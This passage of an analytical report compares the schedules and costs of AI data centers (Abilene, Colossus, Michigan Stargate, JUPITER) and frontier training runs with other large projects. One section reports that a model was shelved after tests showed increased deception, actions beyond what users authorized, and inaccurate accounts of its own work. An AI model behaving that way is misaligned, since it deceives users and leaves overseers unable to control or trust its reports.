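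Whether Abilene was late also depends on the baseline. Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported a plan to complete the project in 2026 with 1.2 gigawatts of total power, and Epoch AI estimates that the project met that plan. It was late relative to the permits for individual buildings.

### Colossus and temporary equipment

Colossus, the first large data center of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), holds the speed record. The company installed 100,000 processors in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that people in the industry would typically call 16 months very impressive for a similar project.

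The company saved time by starting with an existing building and temporary equipment. Cleanview records mobile generators arriving at the site in June 2024, three months before the first cluster began work. The permanent systems came much later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that the second substation was nearly connected in March 2025 and that the third looked complete only in February 2026. By then the company had also replaced all the original air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing power fell by about a quarter for some weeks during the changeover. Colossus started in four months but didn't reach its lasting form for nearly two years. That approach may suit a developer in a hurry, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build a permanent campus in four months.

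Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was slower than its early publicity suggested. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry analysis firm, counted 119 chillers on the site in August 2025, less than six months after xAI bought the warehouse, and described this as going from zero to 200 megawatts. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* repeated a suggestion that a gigawatt might be possible three months later. But the number of chillers on site doesn't measure how much computing capacity is working. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the first cluster starts in October 2025, and the site passes a gigawatt of total power between April and June 2026. That is up to 15.5 months after land clearing, compared with xAI's projection of 12.

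The company also changed the design between stages. The first cluster used air-cooled chillers. For the next, the company added arrays of large fans and moved to a newer version of Nvidia's chip, and a later array had bigger fans. Each new stage was therefore a revised copy of earlier work, which is closer to a platform strategy than to laying identical rows of solar panels.

Outsiders' forecasts also slipped, even over a few months. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when several sites would reach a gigawatt of total power, and later estimates exist for four of them.

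| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Probably not by late November 2026 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

The entry for Prometheus adds the usual 30 percent to the 676 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI lists. None of these forecasts was a company's own baseline, so the differences are not strictly schedule overruns. But forecasters who could see the half-finished buildings from above were still too optimistic by two to four months or more. Anyone planning a campus on an empty field should allow for a larger error.

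### Why power sets the pace

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, models a 100-megawatt data center over a 12-year life in each of ten countries. For an American site worth about $10 billion over that life, it estimates that a one-year delay costs $543 million, or roughly 5.5 percent, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. A developer should therefore be willing to pay twice the usual price for power that arrives a year sooner.

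In the model, the site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue because most of that revenue is only postponed, and because the largest expense, chips, typically comes at the end of construction and is postponed too. The delay still leaves some capital idle, adds interest, and puts a developer that trains its own models behind its competitors.

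The figure is rough. In the same model, a six-month delay costs $353 million and an 18-month delay costs $877 million, so the second six months add much less than the first or third, which is hard to explain. Revenue assumptions also vary widely. Bechtel's estimate, which it considers conservative, is $29 million a day for a gigawatt, less than half of what the Carnegie model implies. The conclusion that time is worth more than cheap electricity seems more reliable than the exact amount, but it depends on demand for computing staying strong.

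Power is the main cause of delay because the equipment and connections it requires take longer than building the hall. Manufacturers make large transformers to order, and in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, Tolomia (2026) reports that the average wait for one was 128 weeks (more than 29 months) in a 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. If a developer ordered a transformer when crews started clearing land, and the hall took 16 months to build, like the first at Abilene, the finished hall would have no grid power for over a year. New power lines and generation can take even longer. Cleanview reports that the time to connect a data center in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven.

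Local conditions explain much of the difference in construction time between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site takes 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The figures are rough medians that mix completed and announced projects and leave out early planning. The chips are the same everywhere, and the buildings could be too, so a German developer could copy an American data hall and still finish 18 months later.

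Many developers now generate their own power, which replaces one custom grid connection with many standard machines. Crusoe ordered 29 gas turbines derived from aircraft engines for Abilene. At another Stargate site in Texas, the developer Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines to produce 2.58 gigawatts. In principle this is an excellent modular design, because each engine supplies less than 4 megawatts and one breakdown barely reduces the total.

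The pipeline and the permit, however, still depend on the site. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for a Stargate site that was to run on 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which could leave thousands of working fuel cells without gas. Private power is also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with $9 to $11 billion for a typical empty building with power.

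Amazon began its New Carlisle campus at around the same time as Abilene, connected it to the grid, and reached a gigawatt first, in March 2026, according to Cleanview. One pair of sites can't show that the grid is generally faster, since Amazon may have found a utility with spare capacity. But it does suggest that a good grid connection, where one exists, matters more than any construction technique. Berg and Ho think a government with emergency powers could concentrate already planned gas plants in one place, though they expect power to be much harder to speed up than the computing cluster.

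### When a higher price is an overrun

The most striking cost increase was at a Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan. The developer, Related Digital, announced it in 2025 at $7 billion and closed the financing in April 2026 at $16 billion. The second figure is 2.3 times the first, a slightly larger increase than the average nuclear plant's. The developer did not reply when Tolomia asked about the difference.

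That ratio is not a cost overrun as the project databases define it. The starting figure is uncertain, because Baxtel, a data center directory, gives the original estimate as $10 billion, which would make the ratio 1.6. If the final investment decision came when investors committed their money, the baseline is $16 billion and there is no overrun yet. Crews had started work some months earlier, so a stricter reading might date the decision to late 2025, but no detailed budget from that time is public.

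The campus does not seem to have doubled in size. Baxtel puts the 2025 plan at around a gigawatt, and Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the law firm that advised the developer, describes three buildings totaling more than a gigawatt. What the budget covers may have changed, though. Seven billion dollars is below Cleanview's range for an empty building with power, while $16 billion is close to Bechtel's construction cost for a gigawatt. The first figure was most likely incomplete, and the later one may also include interest and reserves. The case is better evidence of a poor early estimate than of construction problems.

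General inflation explains little of the increase. According to Tolomia, the cost per watt of conventional data centers rose by 5.5 percent in one index, and another firm expected global construction costs per megawatt to rise by 6 percent in 2026. A third source shows the average cost per square foot rising by 80 percent in a year, but that mostly reflects a change in the type of building, because AI halls have far more power and cooling per square foot.

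The project has also had problems typical of one-off projects. Local officials at first refused the land-use changes it needed, and Blackstone, an investment firm, paused financing talks until the township and the developer reached an agreement, according to Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*. ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* reports that Michigan's attorney general has gone to court to challenge the state's approval of the power contracts. ENR gives a completion target of the end of 2027, while Epoch AI projects the end of 2028.

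Elsewhere the scope has changed. Meta bought more land for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and people working around the site told Fortune (2026) that it was for a second phase. At Abilene, OpenAI dropped a planned expansion to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 megawatts. The first announced cost and the final cost of either campus would therefore be for different projects. Modular sites are particularly prone to such changes in scope because halls are easy to add or remove.

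### Europe's JUPITER supercomputer

JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in western Germany, is a useful case because governments paid for it and announced their plans in advance. It is Europe's first exascale computer, meaning it can perform a billion billion calculations per second. The European Union's supercomputing body chose the site in June 2022, when Jülich expected to install the machine in 2023 or 2024 in a specially designed building. The €500 million budget included about six years of operation.

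The partners then chose a data center made of about 50 prefabricated containers, partly to shorten planning and construction. They signed the contract for the computer in October 2023 and planned to begin installation in early 2024. Germany's chancellor inaugurated JUPITER in September 2025, 23 months after the contract, and that November it passed the exascale mark in the official ranking of supercomputers. It missed the original window by months, which is respectable for a public project with several sponsors. But JUPITER needs less than 20 megawatts, under a fifth of the IT power of a single building at Abilene.

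Much of JUPITER is made of repeated parts. Its main section has about 24,000 identical Nvidia chips in standard racks, and the containers let Jülich replace or add parts later. In 2024, before most of the machine existed, the builders ran a small system of the same design, which gave them a chance to find faults early. A second section was to use Rhea, a new European processor, but that section was still missing at the inauguration because the chip was late. The sponsors wanted to use Rhea to build up a European chip industry, and the delay came from this one component that nobody had made before. The main section, which used proven chips, could start without it, as a modular design should allow.

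JUPITER shows that factory-made units can work in a public data center. Nobody has yet built a second JUPITER with the same containers, so it is unclear whether the next one would be quicker to build.

### Gaps in the record

Flyvbjerg's database has no data center category, and the public substitutes are weaker than they look. Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which would be enough for a good reference class if it included the budget and opening date that each developer approved at the start. Without those baselines, researchers can use it to measure how fast companies build, but not how accurately they predict costs and opening dates.

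Epoch AI estimates that Abilene, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 each cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, although one is a converted factory and another is a new campus with its own power plant. The estimates must rest largely on a standard price multiplied by power, so they cannot show whether one builder was more efficient than another or whether costs fell with practice.

The dates are better but not exact. Where Epoch AI has no other evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. Companies also use "operational" for different events, from the first flow of electricity to a working cluster. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, reviewed 138 projects due in 2025 and found that Meta had the fastest project but was slower on average than the industry. SynMax concludes that construction method matters more than the company. At the least,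 its finding suggests that a builder's most famous site may not be typical of its projects.

A sponsor who looks only at famous sites that were built, such as Abilene and Memphis, will overestimate the chance that a new site opens on schedule, or at all. In *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built*, Robb (2026) cites a study by the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory body, which predicts that half of all planned data centers will either never open or take longer than many expect. In Georgia alone, developers canceled 6 gigawatts of large projects in three months of 2025. Many of these projects existed only on paper, so canceling them was not a failure like abandoning a reactor.

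Finally, data centers keep changing. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so each new largest site is bigger than anything its builders have built before. The chips last four to six years, by Bechtel's estimate, while the building may stand for thirty or forty. Newer chips run hotter and need more power in the same space, so an exact copy of a two-year-old hall might not suit them.

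### The six tests

A data center gets different answers to the six questions depending on whether they concern its halls or its power and site.

| Test | Halls and equipment | Power and site |
|---|---|---|
| Same unit repeated | Yes within a campus, with changes between chip generations | Generators yes, connections and permits no |
| Standard interfaces | Partly, because new chips change the power and cooling they need | Rules differ by utility and government |
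| Useful when partly complete | Yes, one building at a time | No for a substation or pipeline, partly for generators |
| Short cycle | About 12 to 19 months | Often two years or more, and up to seven |
| Lessons carried over | Some, but builders start new halls before the first has run | Few, because the next site has other rules |
| Faults contained | Mostly, if the fault is inside one hall | No, if all the halls share the supply |

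The campus is therefore like a solar farm with an unusually difficult grid connection. Once a sponsor has secured power and permits, it can expect many of the benefits of repetition. Starting construction before then is risky because securing them is the least repeatable part of the project.

Forecasting the parts separately, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend for projects without close comparisons, gives a rough idea of the cost risk. Bechtel's figures are $35 billion for chips, $15 billion for construction and $2 billion for a gigawatt of generation. If the chips cost what the supplier quoted, construction costs 1.58 times its estimate, like the average building in Flyvbjerg's database, and generation costs 1.18 times its estimate, like the average fossil-fuel plant, the total is about $61 billion instead of $52 billion, or 1.17 times the estimate. That overrun is worse than for solar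 farms, close to that for roads and far better than for nuclear plants. Ordinary buildings may be a harsh comparison for repeated halls, and a shortage could raise the price of chips, so the true figure could be lower or higher. The schedule can't be forecast this way, because the opening date depends on whichever part finishes last.

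## The record of frontier training runs

The work inside a data hall can be new even when the hall is a copy of earlier ones. Developers can forecast some results of a large training run from tiny ones, and they recover quickly when a chip fails. But each generation of models tends to be bigger than the last or to use new methods. In most of the best-known setbacks of 2025 and 2026, the computers could handle the training, but the model was not good or safe enough to release.

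### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Nobody can learn much about the cost of a new reactor by building one at a ten-thousandth of the size, but AI developers can do something close to that. During pretraining, a model predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and its average prediction error is the loss. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained much smaller models in the same way, measured their losses and fitted the curve

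L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computing, b is negative, and c is the error that remains however much computing a developer adds. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing. If GPT-4's run had cost $100 million, the largest of those test runs would have cost about $10,000 at the same price per calculation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and checked it on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

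Skills are harder to forecast than loss. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, after setting aside the 15 hardest and sorting the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of these predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a test of reasoning about past decisions, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

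*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the many such curves that researchers have since measured. It finds that nearly all studies put the exponent at about −0.05 when they leave out the constant c. With that exponent, ten times the computing lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. The formula resembles Wright's law, but Wright counted units produced, while this curve depends on the size of a single run. A developer who repeated the same run ten times would not move along it. Scaling laws therefore make a large run more predictable but do not give the developer the savings that come from repetition.

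Developers also use small runs to choose their settings. The most important is the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the model's parameters. If it is too high, the loss can rise sharply, and if it is too low, the run wastes computing. The best value depends on the model's size, and developers can't search for it at full size because, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) puts it, frontier models "can typically only be trained once at the largest scale".

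*Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Korean company Kakao dealt with this for a model of 155 billion parameters. Kakao used a known method that reduces the learning rate in certain layers in proportion to the model's width, so a model eight times as wide uses an eighth of the rate there. With this adjustment, the same setting worked best for models of 0.6 billion and 30.7 billion parameters, whereas without it the best setting shifted. Kakao then trained small models on short stretches of data, found the best rate for each length, fitted a straight line to the logarithms and extended it to 10 trillion tokens.

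Kim and colleagues say the full run used about 98 times as much computing as the five small runs combined. That ratio looks high. A common rule of thumb, six operations per token for each parameter in use, gives a ratio nearer 16 with 17 billion parameters in use at a time. Even at that ratio, the search used only about 6 percent as much computing as the full run. The full model trained stably, so the predicted rate worked, but Kakao trained it only once, so a different rate might have worked better.

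Small mistakes in this process can waste a lot of computing. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that a single search at small scale could set the learning rate for all the larger models, as long as the researchers adjusted it by the right rule. Without the rule, the same training method kept up with a standard one at medium sizes and then fell behind. At the largest size, the standard method would have needed only 70 percent as much computing to get the same result. Tests that stopped at medium size would have missed the problem. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) adds that settings carried over from small models help mainly in the early part of a run, unless developers also adjust other settings.

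### What one run takes from the last

Developers reuse training recipes and data as well as learning rates. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models together in *K2-Horizon* (2026), along with their data, code and logs. Four of them, with between about 4 and 36 billion parameters, shared one recipe and the same 22 trillion tokens of text. After the team adjusted for size, the four models' losses fell along nearly identical curves. This is about as close as pretraining comes to a production line, and it lets engineers suspect a fault as soon as a new run leaves the shared curve.

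The team's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, was not one of the four. It had a different data schedule, and engineers had to return it to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a loss spike (a sudden jump in prediction error). These problems are a reason not to judge the largest run by the smooth record of the smaller ones, though they don't prove that size was the cause.

Other developers report much cleaner runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek stated in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it never rolled the model back, and Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it had trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) also report no loss spikes for a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens. They had first built two smaller models, partly to test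 the data, design and software.

But they also describe earlier attempts at the large model that became unstable. The model consists of many specialized parts, and a component called a router decides which of them process each token. The router malfunctioned in the first runs, so the team changed the rule that spreads work among the parts, took other measures, and started again. A run without a single spike can therefore follow several false starts. This is the baseline problem again, because the project looks smoother when measured from the last attempt than from the first.

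In the same project, an early choice became hard to change. A developer has to settle on a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before training, and every later stage depends on it. Sirovatka and colleagues trained theirs before they had finished collecting text in other languages, so it needs about 15 percent more tokens than DeepSeek's for the same amount of Japanese. The tokenizer also had a rule for splitting numbers that took minutes on documents with very long strings of digits. They could still replace that rule because the new one cut all normal inputs in exactly the same places. A change that produced different tokens would have required retraining the model.

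Growth in size limits how much one training run can copy the last. OpenAI has historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation, according to Epoch AI, although GPT-5 broke the pattern and used less than GPT-4.5. A builder who made each dam 100 times larger than the last would gain little from reusing the design. Larger runs may also encourage repetition, however, because a failed gamble costs more. Epoch AI suggests that frontier developers may prefer proven recipes for this reason.

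Frequent releases are weaker evidence of repetition than they look, because many come from further training of an existing model. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, which leaves no time for an entirely new model in between. When Epoch AI estimated the computing used to train OpenAI's first "o-series" models, which work through a problem before answering, it assumed that they needed between 1 and 30 percent as much as the models they were built on. One large pretraining run can support a whole series of products, so it is more like a platform than one of many similar units.

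Recipes for later training also transfer less well between models than pretraining recipes do. The K2 team writes that its recipes differed most at this stage. When the team applied its reinforcement learning method for mathematics to the smallest model, the model's answers lost nearly all their variety, and the team had to alternate between mathematics and programming instead. Two other small models tended to get stuck repeating themselves after long tasks and needed an extra stage of training. The six models took 58 logged training runs in all.

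In one respect, though, this stage is more modular than pretraining. For its largest model, the K2 team trained five experts from the same checkpoint, one each for search, office work, software tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. Merging their parameters into one model took a few minutes and kept most of each expert's gains. Separate groups can therefore develop some of a model's skills in parallel and combine them, if they start from the same pretrained model. The merged model still had gaps, such as in handling unfamiliar formats for agent tasks, and the team needed another round of training on the whole model to fill them.

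### Interruptions and checkpoints

During a training run, thousands of chips depend on one another. Meta published a detailed record of one run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained the largest version of Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation. Over 54 days, the run stopped 47 times for planned reasons and 419 times unexpectedly, or once every 3.1 hours on average for the unexpected stops. GPUs caused 268 of the unexpected stops, and the rest came from software bugs, network cables, power supplies and other parts.

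Each chip was quite reliable. Sixteen thousand chips running for 3.1 hours make about 50,000 chip-hours, so an average chip, with its share of cables and software, stopped the run about once in six years. But a fault in any one of them could stop all the others. With ten times as many chips and the same fault rate per chip, the run would stop every 19 minutes.

That figure is only as reliable as the assumed fault rate, which varies widely between sources. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta result, an average of 7.9 hours to failure for a job on 1,024 GPUs. *LLM360 K2* (2025), on an earlier model in the K2 series, describes hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs. These two sources may count faults differently from Meta's Llama team.

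| Job | Time between stops | Chip-hours per stop | Implied time between stops on 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1,024 chips | 7.9 hours | 8,000 | 3 minutes |
| Llama 3, about 16,000 chips | 3.1 hours | 50,000 | 19 minutes |
| LLM360 K2, 480 chips | About a week | 80,000 | 30 minutes |

Without checkpoints, Meta would have had to start over after every fault, like Simon's watchmaker Tempus. If faults arrive at random every 3.1 hours on average, the chance of getting through 54 days without one is about 1 in 10^182. With checkpoints, a fault loses only the work since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. If engineers save a checkpoint every ten minutes without slowing the run, and a restart takes five minutes, each fault loses ten minutes on average, five of work and five for the restart. At one fault every 3.1 hours, the run loses about 5 percent of its time.

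At one fault every 19 minutes, the same arrangement would lose more than half its time. To bring the loss back to 5 percent, the engineers would have to cut the time lost per fault to one minute, for instance by saving every minute and restarting in 30 seconds. A larger cluster therefore needs better recovery software as well as more racks.

Developers have so far limited the time lost to failures. Meta spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training, and only three of the stops needed significant work by hand. The LLM360 team kept four spare groups of chips for the 60 in use, so it could replace a broken group and restart from the latest checkpoint. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes hardware failures several times an hour, roughly the rate the Llama figures imply for a much larger cluster. When one group of chips fails, Google's system continues on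 the rest and training stops for tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. Google reported that the system spent 93.4 percent of the time computing, although about 4.5 percent of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks while engineers investigated the model.

Slow chips can be harder to deal with than broken ones. Meta found that a single slow chip could hold back thousands of others, and it built tools to find them. *TrainMover* cites research in which competing programs and network problems slowed training by about 35 percent on average. Meta's power use could also change by tens of megawatts within moments when all the chips paused to save a checkpoint or started again. This ties the run to the power supply, the least repeatable part of the data center.

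Checkpoints protect well against a fault that engineers notice at once, but much less against a flaw in the data or design that has been affecting the model for weeks, since every recent checkpoint includes its effects. The developer then has to go back to a checkpoint from before the flaw or accept the result.

### Experiments and final runs

Most of the computing that developers pay for never goes into a released model. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They took OpenAI's spending from press reports, and that of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock market listing documents.

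| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The shares are estimates with wide margins of error. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the number of operations used to train each published model and calculated how many hours of rented chip time that would require. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million if the chips achieve 25 percent of their top speed and rent for $2 an hour. It costs $37 million at 15 percent of top speed and $16 million at 35 percent. One video model accounts for much of MiniMax's share, which falls to about 12 percent if that model's family is excluded. OpenAI's total also depends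 on a guess about how the company spread its research costs over several years.

The split changes how much a failed final run matters. If final runs take 10 percent of a developer's R&D computing, repeating all of them would raise the total by 10 percent, an overrun ratio of 1.1. If a quarter of attempts failed and the developer repeated each run until it succeeded, a run would take 1.33 attempts on average and the total would rise by about 3 percent, so a failed final run would add far less to the developer's total than a failed reactor adds to a nuclear project's.

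A developer in a close race may mind the months lost to repeating a training run much more than the money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days. Middle values give a cost of roughly $400 million, or about 8 percent of OpenAI's R&D computing spending for the year. A complete repeat would have taken another three to five months.

The other 90 percent includes experiments at various sizes, computing to generate artificial training data, and large models that the company never released, so not all of it is cheap repetition. A failed large run appears in the accounts as research. If a developer trains a model three times and releases the third, the first two attempts add to the apparent share for experiments. The split shows how much work surrounds a final run, but not how much of that work was planned experiments and how much was overruns.

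Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's spending fits this prediction and Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds. The figures may also soon be out of date. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though that includes the cost of serving users.

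### Models that finish training and disappoint

A training run can fail as a computation, or it can produce a disappointing model. The computation fails when chips break down or the loss shoots up and does not recover. Engineers usually notice within minutes or hours, and a checkpoint limits how much work is lost. A model can disappoint even when every chip worked and the loss fell as forecast. The developer learns of that problem only when it tests what the model can do, after spending most of the money.

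GPT-4.5 is an early example of the second kind. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that at least two large training runs for OpenAI's project, then called Orion, had fallen short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks the final run had ended about five months earlier. The model worked and was in many ways an improvement, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that used less computing.

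Meta had similar trouble with Behemoth, the largest model planned for its Llama 4 family. In May 2025 the Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Unlike a half-finished dam, Behemoth had already been of some use, because Meta had used it as a teacher to train a smaller Llama 4 model, which it did release.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly announced in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but Google missed that date. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the model was too weak at programming. Google added more programming examples to the training data in late June, which helped less than it had hoped, and then reportedly restarted training. It is unclear whether that meant new pretraining or only the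 later stages. According to *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, SemiAnalysis reported in August that Google might have shelved the model and might promote its Gemini 4 series early to fill the gap.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it over safety concerns after internal tests, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, sometimes went beyond what users had authorized, and did not always accurately report what it had done. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the computation had failed.

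Such a fault is hard to repair because training adjusts all the model's parameters together, so OpenAI can't replace the part that handles permission and leave the rest alone. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved by becoming less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. Intel's engineers had the same kind of trouble when speeding up one part of a chip upset the timing of others.

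These four cases can't show how often models disappoint, since journalists report failures at famous companies and seldom write about runs that went as planned. But as far as anyone outside the companies knows, none of the four began with broken hardware. The methods that make pretraining predictable, such as loss forecasts and checkpoints, do little to prevent a model from being bad at programming or exceeding its instructions.

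### Why nobody can compute an overrun rate

To calculate an overrun rate for training runs, researchers would need the budget, schedule and expected result that developers approved at the start of every large run, including the runs they abandoned. Laboratories almost never publish any of this. Technical reports come from teams that finished a model and decided to release it, so a list of runs without rollbacks partly reflects which runs went well enough to be written up. *K2-Horizon* is unusually open about its rollbacks and logs, but gives no approved budget to compare with the outcome.

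Comparing a run's result with the forecast would measure overruns better than cost does, since a developer can always stop on budget, however bad the model is. Suppose a run stays on budget but, like the flawed method described earlier, does only as well as a good recipe would have done with 70 percent of the computing. The developer would have needed 1/0.7 times the computing to reach the planned result, so the run has in effect overrun by 43 percent. Developers could calculate this for pretraining, where they have a predicted loss, but nobody has a comparable scale for honesty or respect for a user's limits.

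### The six tests

The answers differ between the small experiments, the large pretraining run and the later training that follows it.

| Test | Small experiments | Large pretraining run | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit repeated | Yes, many similar runs | No, because size, data and design usually change | Partly, with several runs from one checkpoint |
| Standard interfaces | Mostly, through shared code and tests | Partly, and early choices such as the tokenizer are hard to undo | Partly, but tasks and methods keep changing |
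| Useful when partly complete | Yes | Yes, from a late checkpoint | Yes |
| Short cycle | Hours to weeks | About three to five months for GPT-4.5 | About two weeks for the largest K2-Horizon model |
| Lessons carried over | Yes | Yes for code and settings, less for behavior at a new size | Less, because recipes differ between models |
| Faults contained | Yes | Hardware faults yes, flaws in data or design no | Often no, because improving one behavior can worsen another |

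Pretraining does better on these tests than its reputation as a giant one-off suggests. It takes months instead of years, an unfinished run still leaves a working model, and much of the method carries over from one generation to the next. It does worst on sameness, the property that matters most in the theory. A run repeats the same step many times, about 1.2 million in Meta's plan for Llama 3. But unlike a solar panel, each step starts from the result of the one before, so a bad step can spoil those that follow.

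### Which comparison fits best

The solar comparison fails because a second identical training run adds almost nothing. The developer already has the model and can copy it at very little cost, whereas the hundredth panel in a solar farm adds as much power as the first. Training is closer to developing a solar panel than to installing one. A solar farm is a better comparison for the data center that serves the finished model to users, where every additional rack can run another copy.

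Developers and researchers still have a few reasons to repeat a run. An independent group might want to check that a published recipe gives the claimed result. A company that can't get a competitor's model has to train its own, so several developers may pay for similar runs. The K2 team's four related models helped researchers see how size changes behavior. But in each case the purpose is knowledge or access, and the second model adds little to what the first can do.

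Like training runs, IT projects have interdependent parts and tend to produce a few very bad surprises. The comparison is useful for the software that coordinates the chips and for later training, where developers, like buyers of a business system, may change their minds about what they want. It is less useful for pretraining, because few IT managers can predict a project's result from a trial at a ten-thousandth of the cost.

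Spending on drug development looks more like spending on AI training. A drug company tests many candidates cheaply, takes a few into large, expensive trials, and can make a successful drug for much less than it cost to discover. Most candidates that reach human trials never reach patients, often because they don't work well enough or aren't safe. Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra had the same two problems. But a drug that fails its last trial is usually worth little, while an AI developer can retrain a disappointing model or use it to teach another. Drug trials also take years, and their early results predict later ones less reliably than small training runs predict the loss of large ones.

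Developing successive versions of a rocket is the best single comparison for planning a training program. The builders keep their tools, staff and much of the design, and they learn something from each version that helps with the next. They also face new problems whenever they make a big jump in size, as SpaceX did with Starship. A failed training run, unlike a failed launch, destroys no hardware, and a checkpoint saves most of the work. But success is harder to judge in training, because a developer may need months of testing to find out whether a model does what it should, whereas anyone can see whether a rocket reached orbit.

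A sponsor could therefore budget for the computing as it would for a new version of a proven rocket, and treat the release date as less certain, like that of a drug still in trials. The computing budget should be fairly reliable for a model of familiar size and design, but the sponsor should expect to pay for more than one attempt if the model is 100 times larger or relies on a new training method.

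## Multinational projects that divided the work into modules

When several governments pay for a machine, each usually wants its own companies and laboratories to build part of it. The simplest way to satisfy them is to divide the machine into different parts and give each partner a few. Under this approach, called decomposition, no partner builds a long series of the same part to learn from. Partners can also share out copies of one part, but each then makes fewer copies than a single supplier would, and someone has to make sure that copies from different countries fit together.

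Four scientific projects divided the work in different ways. The cost figures below mix currencies and price years, and two cover only the American share, so they can't be used to rank the projects.

| Project | Repeated parts | Makers | Planned and later cost | Planned and actual dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, a fusion reactor in France | 9 vessel sectors, 18 large magnets, 54 divertor cassettes | Seven members, often several for one part | $10 billion, then about $20 billion, but no true total exists | First experiments in 2020, now 2034 |
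| International Space Station | Solar arrays and little else | The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada | NASA's part: $17.4 billion, then about $30 billion | Complete in 2002, actually 2011 |
| Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva | 1,232 main magnets of one design | Firms in France, Germany and Italy | 2.6 billion Swiss francs, then about 3.1 billion | Start in 2005, actually 2008, with a year of repairs after that |
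| ALMA, a telescope in Chile | 66 antennas in four designs | Suppliers for North America, Europe and Japan | American share: $344 million, then $499 million | Complete in 2012, opened in 2013 |

### How ITER's members shared out a reactor

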